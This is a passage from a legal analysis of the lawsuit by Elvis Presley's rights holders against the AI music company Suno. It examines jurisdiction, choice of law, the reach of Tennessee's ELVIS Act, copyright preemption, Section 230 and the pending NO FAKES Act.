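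The Elvis plaintiffs might have done better in Nashville than those publishers did. The judge gave weight to the lack of evidence that Anthropic had sold anything to Tennesseans through its website, whereas some of Suno's paying subscribers presumably live in the state. But the plaintiffs would have had to win the argument over jurisdiction before the court could consider anything else.

Suno has already objected to being sued far from home, in the Illinois suit by David Woulard and other musicians. Suno (2026) argued that it offers the same product everywhere and doesn't seek out customers in Illinois. If a website's availability were enough for jurisdiction, it said, a company could be sued in every state whose residents it failed to block. It also argued that it doesn't matter that Cloudflare, a security contractor, routes Illinois traffic through computers in Chicago, because the user's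 location determines the route.

These arguments are weaker in California. In its Illinois brief, Suno says that it develops and trains its model in Massachusetts "with potential activity in California or New York", and it filed that brief before the San Francisco office opened. Ninth Circuit law is also now more favorable to plaintiffs than the Illinois and Tennessee rulings that Suno cites. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian alleged that Shopify, a Canadian company that handles payments for online shops, had put tracking software on his phone. The Ninth Circuit held that an online business can aim its conduct at California even if it treats Californians the same as everyone else. This may be a reason for filing in California, although none of the plaintiffs' lawyers has said so publicly.

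Suno's best remaining argument is that this dispute has little to do with California. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), several hundred people from other states joined Californians in suing a drug company in California. The Supreme Court ruled that the state's courts had no power over the nonresidents' claims, because the nonresidents had neither bought nor taken the drug there. Suno could make the same argument about a Memphis company suing over songs that people in other states made.

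*Keeton v. Hustler Magazine* (1984) is closer to the facts, and it favours the plaintiffs. Kathy Keeton, who lived in New York, sued an Ohio publisher for libel in New Hampshire. She had hardly any connections there, but the deadline to sue had passed in every other state. The Supreme Court let her proceed because Hustler regularly sold magazines in New Hampshire, and it let her seek damages for the harm done in every state. If Californians can readily order Presley-like songs from Suno, the plaintiffs have a decent argument. The argument would be stronger still if engineers in San Francisco worked on the model that produced the songs. Suno has to object to the court's jurisdiction over it in its first response to the complaint, or it loses the right to do so.

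### Presley's home when he died

A federal court in California uses California's choice-of-law rules to decide which state's law applies, so it does not automatically apply California law. This follows from *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941), in which a federal court in Delaware had to decide whether a New York rule on interest applied to a $100,000 jury award. The Supreme Court told it to answer as a Delaware state court would, so that state and federal courts in the same city would not reach different results in the same case. The Ninth Circuit applies the same principle to supplemental claims.

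California has one choice-of-law rule for ownership and another for most wrongs. Under the ownership rule, section 946 of the Civil Code, the law of the owner's domicile, or permanent home, normally governs personal property. A postmortem right of publicity is property, so the law of the state where a celebrity was domiciled at death determines whether the heirs have one.

The Ninth Circuit applied that rule to Princess Diana in *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002). Franklin Mint was selling Diana dolls, plates and jewellery without permission, and her estate and memorial fund sued in California. They argued that California's statute on dead celebrities must protect Diana because it covers acts in the state. The court held that the sentence about acts in the state limited the statute's scope but did not replace the rule about domicile. Diana's home was in Britain, where no postmortem right existed,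 so her heirs had no such right to enforce in California.

The same rule defeated the claim of Marilyn Monroe's heirs, although she died in her house in Los Angeles. After her death in 1962, her executor told the tax authorities that her real home was New York, which reduced the estate's Californian taxes. Decades later, when California's law had become much more valuable, the company that held her rights argued that she had been a Californian. In *Milton H. Greene Archives v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held the company to her executor's statement. New York had recognised no postmortem right, so a photographer's archive could keep selling pictures of her without paying for her identity.

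A state can depart from the domicile rule if its legislature says so clearly. Jimi Hendrix was also domiciled in New York when he died in 1970. Washington, where he was born, later passed a statute protecting dead celebrities wherever they had lived. A trial judge ruled this unconstitutional, but in *Experience Hendrix v. Hendrixlicensing.com* (2014) the Ninth Circuit upheld it for the sale of unlicensed Hendrix goods inside Washington. The court declined to decide whether the statute could cover sales in other states.

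Presley's side is in a far better position than the heirs in any of these cases. Presley died at Graceland, and his will opens by describing him as a resident and citizen of Shelby County, Tennessee. He had owned houses in California, but nobody seems to have suggested that he was domiciled there. A California court should therefore look to Tennessee law to decide whether a right survived him, who holds it and how long it lasts. The doubt about singers who died before 2024 would remain, because it concerns what Tennessee law provides.

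The domicile rule determines whether the plaintiffs own a right in Presley's voice, but not which uses of that voice are unlawful. Similarly, Tennessee law decides who inherits a Memphis man's car, but Ohio law sets the speed limit when his daughter drives it there. Diana's and Monroe's heirs had no right at all, so the Ninth Circuit never had to choose between different states' lists of forbidden uses. The Elvis plaintiffs can cite those cases to show that they own a right, but they need a further argument to invoke the publication and tool provisions of the ELVIS Act.

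### Choosing the law that covers the use

For that argument, California has what its courts call the governmental-interest test. The judge takes three steps:

1. Compare the laws of the states involved, to see whether they differ on the point in dispute.
2. If they do, ask whether each state has a real interest in having its own law applied to these facts.
3. If more than one does, apply the law of the state whose policy would suffer more from being set aside.

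A California court applies its own state's law unless a party asks it to apply another state's, so the plaintiffs have to argue that Tennessee law should apply. The judge can also choose the law separately for each issue, applying one state's law to ownership and another's to liability.

The laws plainly differ.

| | Tennessee | California | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law protect a dead singer's voice? | Yes, real or simulated | Yes, with special rules for digital replicas since 2025 | Apparently not; the statute lists only name, portrait and picture, and no right after death seems to exist |
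| How long would Presley's right last? | As long as its owners keep using it | Until August 2047, 70 years after his death | No right |
| Which uses are unlawful? | Advertising and selling; making the voice available to the public; supplying certain tools | Use on products or in advertising; making or distributing a replica in a recording or audiovisual work | Use for advertising or trade |
| Where must the use take place? | The Act does not specify | "Directly in this state" | "Within the commonwealth" |

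An amendment that took effect in January 2025 brought California's statute, section 3344.1 of the Civil Code, closer to Tennessee's. It makes a person liable for producing, distributing or making available a digital replica of a dead person's voice in a sound recording without consent. The replica must be computer-generated, "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as the person's voice. A convincing Presley vocal from Suno would seem to fit, and the plaintiffs would not have to show that Suno was advertising anything. But California has no counterpart to Tennessee's tool provision.

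The second step rules out some states, or at least weakens their claims. Tennessee has an obvious interest, since its legislature wrote the Act to protect musicians' identities and the property belongs to a Memphis business. California's interest looks fairly small, because no Presley rights holder is known to be Californian and California's legislature limited its own statute to acts inside the state. But California does have an interest in songs that Californians generate or that Suno's San Francisco staff help to produce.

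Massachusetts's interest is harder to assess. Suno can argue that the state has chosen to let anyone use the identities of the dead, and that a company in Cambridge should be able to rely on that choice. The plaintiffs can answer that Massachusetts just hasn't passed a law yet. A legislature's failure to create a right is weak evidence that it meant to protect the conduct the right would forbid. Still, courts usually accept that a state has some interest in the legal burdens on companies that operate there.

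If the judge reaches the third step, two California Supreme Court rulings support different outcomes. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), brokers in Atlanta secretly recorded phone calls with clients in California. Georgia law allowed this, but California law required everyone's consent. The court applied California law because otherwise any company could avoid the state's protections for Californians by calling from somewhere else. Tennessee could make much the same argument about a company that sends Presley's voice into Memphis from Massachusetts.

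*McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010) is better for Suno. A man was exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma in 1957 and became ill decades later, after moving to California. Oklahoma's law barred his claim, and the California Supreme Court applied it. The court said a state ordinarily has the predominant interest in regulating conduct within its borders. Suno would argue that it built and runs its model in Massachusetts, so Tennessee law should not govern how it does so.

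The difference between the two cases is probably where the harm happened. The Atlanta brokers invaded the privacy of people in California, whereas everything harmful in *McCann* happened in Oklahoma. On that reading, Tennessee law should govern when Suno's songs reach listeners in Tennessee. When somebody makes and hears a song entirely outside the state, the plaintiffs can point only to a Memphis company's financial loss, which seems a weak reason to prefer Tennessee's law.

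*Kearney* could also limit the plaintiffs' damages. The court refused to award damages for recordings the brokers had already made, since the brokers could reasonably have thought that Georgia law applied. Suno might ask for similar leniency, but the ELVIS Act had received so much publicity by October 2026 that the request would be somewhat unconvincing.

Judges often put off a choice-of-law ruling until they know more about what happened and where. If this judge leaned towards California law, the plaintiffs could ask to add a claim under section 3344.1. Presley's heirs would not face the problem that defeated Diana's, because Tennessee recognises a right after death. They could recover damages only for uses that occurred after they registered their claim with California's secretary of state. It isn't obvious why the plaintiffs left this claim out, but they may want one law to cover every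 song in the country, which the Californian statute can't do.

### How far the ELVIS Act reaches

Even if the court chooses Tennessee law, the ELVIS Act might not cover the songs in question. Courts in Tennessee, as in most states, generally presume that a statute applies only within the state unless its wording shows otherwise. The Act's liability provisions refer to "the public" and "any medium" but don't mention a place. The plaintiffs could read that as covering the public everywhere, but courts usually apply the presumption when a statute doesn't say where it applies.

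An antitrust ruling suggests how Tennessee courts might handle conduct that crosses state lines. In *Freeman Industries v. Eastman Chemical* (2005), the Tennessee Supreme Court held that the state's antitrust law applies when anticompetitive conduct substantially affects Tennessee commerce, wherever the conduct took place. It ruled against a New York buyer that had not shown such an effect. A similar rule for the ELVIS Act would let the plaintiffs sue over songs produced in Massachusetts that substantially harm the Presley business in Tennessee. Suno would argue that an Elvis song generated for one user in Oregon has no substantial effect in Tennessee.

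The federal Constitution limits how far a state's law can reach. It gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too much. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law against selling meat from pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all of the pigs lived in other states, so in practice the law regulated farms in places like Iowa. The producers argued that a state law with such effects elsewhere is nearly always invalid. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, explaining that most of the earlier cases were about states favouring their own businesses over outsiders.

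Suno would find it hard to avoid that ruling for songs that reach Tennessee, because the Act treats companies in Nashville and Cambridge the same. Suno might argue that it can't tell where a song will end up, so it would have to follow Tennessee's rule everywhere, but the pork producers made a very similar argument about their supply chain. A court could still weigh the burden on interstate commerce against the benefits to Tennessee, but challengers rarely win on that basis.

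Suno has a stronger constitutional argument about songs that have no link to Tennessee. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished an older case about a state law that directly regulated out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the state. The Ninth Circuit applied a similar limit in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015). California required a 5% royalty for the artist when a work was resold, even in another state if the seller lived in California, and the court struck down the part about sales outside the state. *Ross* has weakened some of the reasoning behind that decision, but a judge in San Francisco would still have to address it before applying the ELVIS Act to a song made and played only in Ohio.

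### A song made in Ohio and heard in Memphis

Suppose a user in Columbus, Ohio, asks Suno for a ballad, and the vocal is recognisably Presley's. A computer in Virginia generates the audio, using a model that Suno built in Massachusetts. The user leaves the song on a public page, and a fan in Memphis plays it.

The federal court in California can hear the claim about this song if the claim belongs to the same dispute as the copyright claims. The court's power over Suno is less certain, since nothing in the story happened in California. The plaintiffs would need to rely either on *Keeton*, by showing that Suno delivers the same kind of song to Californians, or on the San Francisco office's work on the model.

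Tennessee law decides who owns the right, because Presley's home was in Memphis. Ohio and Virginia have little interest in how his voice is used, since neither the rights holders nor Suno is based there. The server's location matters least. Suno told the Illinois court that where a contractor happens to route traffic is a matter of chance, so it could hardly object if the plaintiffs said the same about Virginia. That leaves Tennessee and Massachusetts, and the fan's presence in Memphis favors Tennessee for the same reason that the clients' presence in California favored California in *Kearney*.

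Playing the song in Memphis also brings it within the Act's reach. Either Suno or the user made Presley's voice available to a member of the public in Tennessee, so applying the publication provision doesn't extend it beyond the state's borders. Which of them did so is a separate question that doesn't depend on geography.

If there were no fan, and the user in Columbus played the song at home and then deleted it, Presley's rights holders would still own the same right under Tennessee law. But nobody in Tennessee would have heard the song, and the presumption about territory and the *Sam Francis* ruling would both favour Suno. The plaintiffs could then argue only that Suno harmed a Memphis business from a distance.

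Each provision of the Act probably has a different connection to Tennessee. The publication provision depends on where people can hear the song, and the use provision presumably depends on where the advertising or selling happens. The tool provision concerns the supply of a service, so it might be enough that Tennesseans can subscribe to Suno, even if all the Elvis songs came from users in other states. That would make it the easiest provision for the plaintiffs to connect to Tennessee, though they would first have to meet its primary-purpose requirement.

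Press reports don't mention where anyone made the nearly 50 recordings in the exhibits. If the plaintiffs' lawyers generated them in Nashville, Suno delivered each one to Tennessee. Suno would object that the plaintiffs had created the connection to Tennessee themselves, and courts tend to discount contacts that a plaintiff creates. Suno's logs would be much better evidence if they showed that people unconnected to the plaintiffs had generated or played Presley-like songs in Tennessee.

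### What a move to Massachusetts would change

Suno will quite likely ask to move the case to Boston. Section 1404(a) of the federal judicial code allows a transfer "for the convenience of parties and witnesses, in the interest of justice". In Illinois, Suno argued that its key witnesses and documents are in Massachusetts and that judges there already know the facts from related cases. One of those cases is the major labels' suit, in which Presley's label, Sony, is a plaintiff.

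Suno's rival Udio has already won a transfer on a motion of this kind. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Udio wins transfer of Woulard’s lawsuit to SDNY* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Judge Sara Ellis moved Woulard's parallel suit against Udio from Illinois to New York, where three other suits against the company were pending. The Elvis plaintiffs have a somewhat better reason to stay in California than Woulard had to stay in Illinois, because Suno has an office in San Francisco and engineers who may be witnesses. But courts give less weight to a plaintiff's choice of court when the plaintiff lives elsewhere, and Elvis Presley Enterprises is not a California company.

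A transfer for convenience would not change the choice-of-law rules. In *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the new court must apply the state law that the original court would have applied, so that a defendant can't get a more favorable law by moving the case. If this case moved to Boston, the judge there would still have to work through California's three steps.

Different choice-of-law rules would apply if the Californian court had no power over Suno. The court could still send the case to one that does, as the Nashville judge did in *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, but it would use another statute, and the rule in *Van Dusen* wouldn't apply. The Boston judge would then use Massachusetts's choice-of-law rules, which look for the state with the closest relationship to the dispute and draw on the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential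 summary by legal scholars. For an invasion of privacy that reaches many states, the *Restatement* usually favours the law of the victim's home state, if the material appeared there. By analogy, that might well lead back to Tennessee law, so Suno could win the argument about jurisdiction without gaining anything on the ELVIS Act claim.

A move to Boston would matter more for federal law, because a judge there would normally follow the First Circuit on copyright and preemption instead of the Ninth. The sound-alike rulings in *Midler* and *Waits* would be persuasive authority there but not binding.

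The Boston court has already had one chance to consider a state-law claim about Suno's use of musicians' identities, but the plaintiffs didn't defend the claim. In a class action, the country singer Tony Justice and others alleged that Suno had violated a state consumer-protection law by using artists' voices and other identifiers. Suno replied that federal copyright law displaced the claim and that the plaintiffs hadn't pleaded it in enough detail. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026), the plaintiffs then told the court that citing the statute had been a mistake and asked to plead unfair competition under the common law instead.

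### Asking Tennessee's highest court

When a federal court applies state law that no state court has interpreted, it has to predict what the state's highest court would decide. Federal judges have predicted poorly in cases about Presley. Judge Merritt wrongly predicted that Tennessee would end the right of publicity at its owner's death, and a year later the federal appeals court in New York deferred to his prediction in a dispute over a memorial poster of Presley.

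Most states have a procedure, called certification, that lets a federal court ask the state's highest court a question of state law. The Tennessee Supreme Court's Rule 23 allows this when the answer will determine the case and none of that court's decisions controls the question. The federal court sends the question in writing with a statement of the facts, and the two sides then file briefs in Nashville. The Tennessee Supreme Court can refuse to answer, but if it does answer, the federal court treats the answer as Tennessee law and goes on with the case.

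The federal court might use the procedure to ask whether the Act protects the voices of singers who died before 2024, what "primary purpose or function" means, or whether the publication provision covers songs that nobody in Tennessee heard. The justices would be more likely to accept a question about what the Act means than one that depends on how Suno's model works.

The trial judge in California probably can't ask the Tennessee Supreme Court how to interpret the ELVIS Act. That court's Rule 23 accepts questions only from the United States Supreme Court, federal appeals courts, and federal trial and bankruptcy courts in Tennessee. The Ninth Circuit could ask on appeal, but the trial judge would first have to predict how the Tennessee court would rule.

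That could take years if the appeal waits for a final judgment. The trial judge can shorten the wait by allowing an early appeal on a legal question that might end the case or a large part of it, if the Ninth Circuit agrees to hear it. A ruling on whether the Act covers Presley's voice would be a good candidate. A federal judge in Memphis or Nashville could send the question immediately, but moving the case there would require showing that Suno can be sued in Tennessee, or getting its consent. Suno would rather litigate in Massachusetts and has no obvious reason to agree.

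## Federal statutes that could defeat the claim

Even if Tennessee law protects Presley's voice and covers the songs in question, a federal statute could override it. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, a doctrine called preemption. The Copyright Act preempts state laws that duplicate copyright. Section 230 shields online services from many claims over content supplied by others. Congress has also been debating whether to override state AI laws more generally.

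Suno has already argued copyright preemption in a motion against Jason Isbell and his co-plaintiffs. Judge Kelley denied the motion after the plaintiffs filed a new complaint, so there is no ruling on the argument yet. Klein's account of the motion mentions no defence under Section 230.

### The two steps of section 301

Section 301 of the Copyright Act abolishes state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright and that cover the kinds of work copyright deals with. Congress wanted one national copyright system rather than fifty. Judges in the Ninth Circuit apply the section in two steps:

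1. Does the subject matter of the state claim fall within the subject matter of copyright?
2. Are the rights that the plaintiff asserts equivalent to the exclusive rights of a copyright owner?

Federal law displaces the claim only if the answer to both is yes, so the Elvis plaintiffs need to win on only one.

Copyright's subject matter is original work "fixed" in some lasting form, such as a written song, a recording or a photograph. For the first step, courts treat this subject matter as wider than what copyright protects. An alphabetical phone directory is too unoriginal for copyright, but a state can't give its publisher an exclusive right to copy it. Otherwise states could restrict the copying of material that Congress had left free for anyone to copy.

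The second step compares the state right with the rights in section 106 of the Act, which include copying, adapting, distributing and publicly performing a work. The state right is equivalent if a person can violate it just by doing one of those things, but not if the plaintiff must also prove an "extra element" that changes the nature of the claim. For example, a trade-secret claim usually survives because the plaintiff has to prove a breach of confidence or some other improper means. Courts generally don't count knowledge or intent as such an element, because the defendant's conduct is the same with or without it.

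A Suno track might have new words, a new tune and a vocal that people readily identify as Presley's. The track is a sound recording, which is squarely within copyright's subject matter, but the voice is not a work. Whether the claim survives the first step therefore depends on whether a judge thinks the claim is about the track or the voice.

The age of Presley's recordings makes little difference to whether section 301 preempts the claim. He made most of his hits before 1972, and section 301 originally did not preempt state rights in recordings that old. But the 2018 law that gave those recordings federal protection also extended section 301's preemption to them, for conduct that began after the law passed.

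### Suno's argument for preemption

According to Klein, Suno argued in the Isbell case that Congress chose not to protect artistic style, and that publicity claims would create "a shadow state law IP regime" overlapping copyright. That is a good argument against a pure style claim. But the Elvis plaintiffs are suing over a voice, so Suno needs a more specific argument, and the obvious source is section 114(b) of the Copyright Act.

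Under Section 114(b), the rights of a sound recording's owner do not extend to an independent recording of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate" the original. The congressional committee report explained that imitation does not infringe even when a performer tries to simulate another's performance as exactly as possible. Suno can argue that Congress deliberately gave record companies control of their recordings while leaving everyone else free to imitate them, and that Tennessee has forbidden what Congress meant to allow.

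The Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989). Florida had banned using a moulding process to copy boat hulls, including unpatented ones. The Court struck down the ban because federal patent law leaves unpatented designs open to copying.

But section 114(b) limits only the rights of people who own recordings. It does not give anyone a positive right to imitate a singer or mention singers' rights in their own identities. The committee report on section 301 also said that state publicity rights would survive where the claim involved something like an invasion of personal rights. The Ninth Circuit considered *Bonito Boats* in Tom Waits's case and upheld his verdict.

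Two other Ninth Circuit rulings help Suno more, because both held that federal law preempted the plaintiff's publicity claim. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the singer Debra Laws had recorded "Very Special" in 1981. Her record company later licensed a sample of it to Sony, which used it in Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J's "All I Have". Laws sued for misappropriation of her voice. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted her claim because Sony had used only a recorded performance, with the permission of the recording's owner. The court did not think the commercial-use requirement in California's statute made her claim different enough from a copyright claim.

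In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), two former college basketball players objected when a company sold downloads of photographs from their championship game. The Ninth Circuit said that a publicity claim survives when it targets the use of a person's likeness on merchandise or in advertising, but not when the defendant simply distributes a copyrighted picture of the person for personal use. The court had earlier allowed a claim by a group of surfers in *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001) because the clothing company had put their photograph in a catalogue to sell clothes.

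Most people who use Suno presumably make songs for their own enjoyment, and the press has reported no Suno advertisement featuring Presley. The case therefore somewhat resembles *Maloney*. The ELVIS Act's publication provision is especially vulnerable to preemption at the second step, because it requires no commercial purpose and its verbs ("publishes, performs, distributes, transmits") resemble the rights listed in section 106. It is probably the plaintiffs' best provision on the facts, but its breadth also makes it easier to describe as equivalent to copyright.

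The plaintiffs can answer that they must prove listeners readily identify Presley, which no copyright owner has to prove. That is a real difference, but Laws, whose actual voice was on the record, lost despite it. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument at the first step.

### Why a voice is different from a recording

In both *Laws* and *Maloney*, the defendant used an existing copyrighted work with its owner's permission, and the plaintiff tried to block that use. In Bette Midler's case, the defendant used an imitator and no recording of hers. The Ninth Circuit let her sue because copyright does not cover a voice, and in *Laws* it distinguished her case on that basis.

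A judge in the same federal district as the Elvis case has applied this reasoning to AI. David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, sued Google over NotebookLM, a product that turns a user's documents into a podcast with synthetic presenters. Greene alleged that the default male voice had his sound, cadence and mannerisms. He filed in a California state court, and Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that his complaint was really about the copying of his broadcasts.

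Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent the case back to state court in July 2026. In his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), he reasoned that the claims concerned the product's output, an imitation of Greene's voice, rather than what Google had fed into it. Google relied on the passage in *Laws* about a vocal performance contained entirely in a copyrighted medium. Breyer answered that a recording can contain a performance but not the whole of a voice, because a voice is never fixed. Google also pointed out that Midler's imitator was human. Breyer thought this made no difference and described Greene's claims as "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

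Judge Breyer's ruling in *Greene v. Google* is about as close as any to the preemption question in the Elvis case, but it has limits. A trial judge's decision does not bind other trial judges. Google also had to overcome a strong presumption against moving a case out of state court. Suno would not face that presumption, though it would still have to prove its defence. As Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) notes, Breyer stopped after the first step of the preemption test, so he did not decide whether a right in a voice is equivalent to a copyright.

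Breyer warned in a footnote that if Greene meant the copying itself was unfair business conduct, the Copyright Act would displace that part of his claim. The warning could also apply to the Elvis plaintiffs, because their complaint describes Presley's identity as stolen and stored on Suno's servers. The more they attribute the wrong to the copying of his records, the more their voice claim looks like a second copyright claim. They may use the same exhibits for both kinds of claim, but they need to explain which part of each exhibit shows a violation of which right.

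| What the plaintiffs object to | Closest ruling | Probable effect on the voice claim |
|---|---|---|
| A new song in a simulated Presley voice | *Greene* | Survives |
| A new rendition of "All Shook Up" in that voice | *Midler* | Survives, with the song itself left to copyright |
| A track containing part of a genuine Presley recording | *Laws* | Preempted, at least for that part |
| The copying of his recordings to train the model | The footnote in *Greene* | Preempted |

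Suno's arguments in another case make it harder for the company to compare this one with *Laws*. In August 2025, Suno (2025) relied on section 114(b) when it asked the court in Tony Justice's Boston suit to dismiss a claim that its songs were derivative works of existing recordings. In a later brief in the same case, Suno (2025) said its users' songs consisted of "new sounds arranged in novel ways". If that is true, a Suno track in Presley's voice contains no Presley recording and is an imitation like the one in Midler's case. Suno can't easily give up this position because it needs it to defeat copyright claims over its outputs.

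### How courts outside California have treated the question

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a New York case about two voice actors whose voices were cloned, the judge considered copyright, trademark and publicity claims together. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had recorded scripts for anonymous clients they met on Fiverr, a website for freelance work. The clients paid Lehrman $1,200 and assured him that the recordings were for academic research. They paid Sage $400 and told her that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. The clients turned out to be connected with Lovo.

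In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Oetken (2025) dismissed most of the actors' federal claims and thought New York's publicity statute was better suited to balancing the interests involved. As the law firm Offit Kurman explains, he concluded that the actors were in effect seeking copyright protection for their voices as abstractions, whereas copyright protects particular expression.

This supports the Elvis plaintiffs' view that copyright covers the recordings and state law covers the identity of the person on them. It does not settle preemption by itself, because section 301 can displace state protection even for things that copyright leaves unprotected. The plaintiffs must still show that a voice is outside copyright's subject matter altogether.

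Suno could argue for the more flexible test in *Jackson v. Roberts*. The rapper 50 Cent (Curtis Jackson) sued his rival Rick Ross for rapping over a sample of "In Da Club" on a free mixtape in 2015. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) held that federal law displaced the publicity claim, either under section 301 or by implied preemption. Under implied preemption, a court can go beyond the two steps and ask whether a state claim interferes with the copyright system without serving a separate state interest. This test might help Suno's argument about section 114(b). But Ross had used 50 Cent's actual recording, and Tennessee's interest in protecting people from imitation is much easier to separate from copyright.

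Courts have also rejected preemption for AI products that alter existing works. Kyland Young, a reality-television contestant, sued the maker of Reface, an app that lets users swap faces in pictures and video clips. According to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*, a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled in September 2023 that copyright law did not displace his publicity claim.

Plaintiffs who brought other kinds of Tennessee claim have fared worse. In May 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein dismissed Justice's parallel claims against the maker of Udio under Tennessee's consumer-protection statute and common law, holding that the Copyright Act preempted them (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit*, 2026). Neither was an ELVIS Act claim, and Justice's suit was mainly about the use of his recordings.

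In *Justice v. Suno*, the plaintiffs never contested Suno's preemption argument against their consumer-protection claim. Judge F. Dennis Saylor dismissed the claim in August 2026 because they had waived any objection, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*. Suno can't fairly present the dismissal as a ruling that copyright displaces Tennessee law.

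Suno's brief in that case is more revealing than the result. In its opening summary, Suno argued that preemption barred the complaint about training data and the alleged failure to disclose that outputs derived from the plaintiffs' songs. It argued instead that the allegation about misappropriated "brands" and identifiers fell outside the consumer statute, and that the plaintiffs had identified no offending song. Neither of these objections would work in the same form against the Elvis plaintiffs, who have nearly 50 recordings and a statute that expressly covers voices.

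### Section 230 and content "provided by another"

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 so that websites would not be liable for everything their users posted. Its main rule makes a defendant immune if the defendant provides an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information comes from "another information content provider". The statute expressly overrides inconsistent state law.

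Suno plainly provides an online service, and a claim under the ELVIS Act's publication provision treats it as a publisher almost by definition. Whether a claim under the tool provision does so is less clear, because that provision imposes liability for supplying a product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product. The Elvis plaintiffs could describe their tool claim similarly.

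The third condition is the hardest for Suno. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A song can therefore have more than one provider, and Suno loses the immunity if it is one of them.

The leading Ninth Circuit case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them with flatmates. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory material and so was not immune from liability for it. The site was immune for what users wrote in an open comments box. Under the court's test, a service loses immunity if it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

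Suno might have a reasonable Section 230 argument if a user wrote lyrics that libelled someone. But the ELVIS Act claim is about the voice, which Suno's model generated. Suno can reply that its product is a neutral tool and that the user caused the problem by typing Presley's name or getting around the filter. A user who did that may well share the responsibility, but Suno may still have contributed, and the reply fails completely if the user never asked for Presley.

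Suno's public song pages do little to strengthen a Section 230 defense, because when a user publishes a song that Suno's model made, Suno is hosting content it helped to create. The immunity would fit better if a user uploaded a clone of Elvis's voice made with another company's software and Suno only stored and played it.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects generative AI. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have said much the same. Neither his remark nor their later opinion is law, but both match the ordinary meaning of the statute's phrase "in whole or in part".

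### A disagreement about intellectual property

Section 230 does not bar the plaintiffs' copyright claims, because it has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception also covers state publicity rights.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of erotic photographs sued companies that hosted and processed payments for websites with stolen pictures. Its claims included violations of the models' publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit held that "intellectual property" in Section 230 means federal intellectual property only. The court reasoned that state laws vary so much that a website exposed to all of them would lose the protection Congress meant to provide.

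The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera in a New York shop had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, without her knowledge. The picture later appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. By two votes to one, the court held that the exception covers state intellectual property laws too, and that Pennsylvania's publicity right is one of them. The majority relied on Congress's use of "any law" rather than "any federal law".

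The Third Circuit's reading seems more natural, but a judge in California has to follow *CCBill*. The Elvis plaintiffs can't use the exception for their ELVIS Act claim there, even though Tennessee calls the right in a voice a property right, so they have to show that Suno helped create the songs. California is a poor choice on this point, though it may have been a good one for personal jurisdiction and for the law on sound-alikes.

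A transfer to Boston could help Elvis Presley Enterprises. In *Universal Communication Systems v. Lycos* (2007), the First Circuit treated a claim under Florida's trademark law as outside Section 230, although it did not discuss the question at length. A Boston judge would therefore be freer to agree with *Hepp*. This gives Suno a small reason to hesitate before requesting a transfer, though probably not a decisive one if Suno doubts that Section 230 covers its own model's output.

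### The NO FAKES Act in late 2026

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right in a person's voice and visual likeness. Anyone who distributed an unauthorised digital replica could be liable, as could suppliers of certain products that make replicas. Online platforms could keep their protection from liability by removing replicas after a complaint. The bill would set damages of $5,000 to $25,000 for each replica, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

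The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the current version, S. 4591, on 18 June 2026. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, reported that some senators still wanted changes to protect speech, and that the House committee had not taken up its companion bill. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill on the Senate calendar from 24 June, with sixteen sponsors from both parties. On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of its lead sponsors, tried to pass it in the Senate, but Ted Cruz of Texas alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill had not become law when Vermeer wrote in mid-November. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

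The bill would displace later state laws on digital replicas but spare claims under state statutes or common law that existed on 2 January 2025. The ELVIS Act took effect six months before that date. Donaldson says the bill would not preempt the Act, while Byte Back says the Act would "likely" be safe. Byte Back's caution is understandable, because the Act never uses the term "digital replica" and also covers human mimics. Still, an exception for existing replica laws would probably cover the best-known one. If Tennessee strengthened its statute now, the new parts might not be protected.

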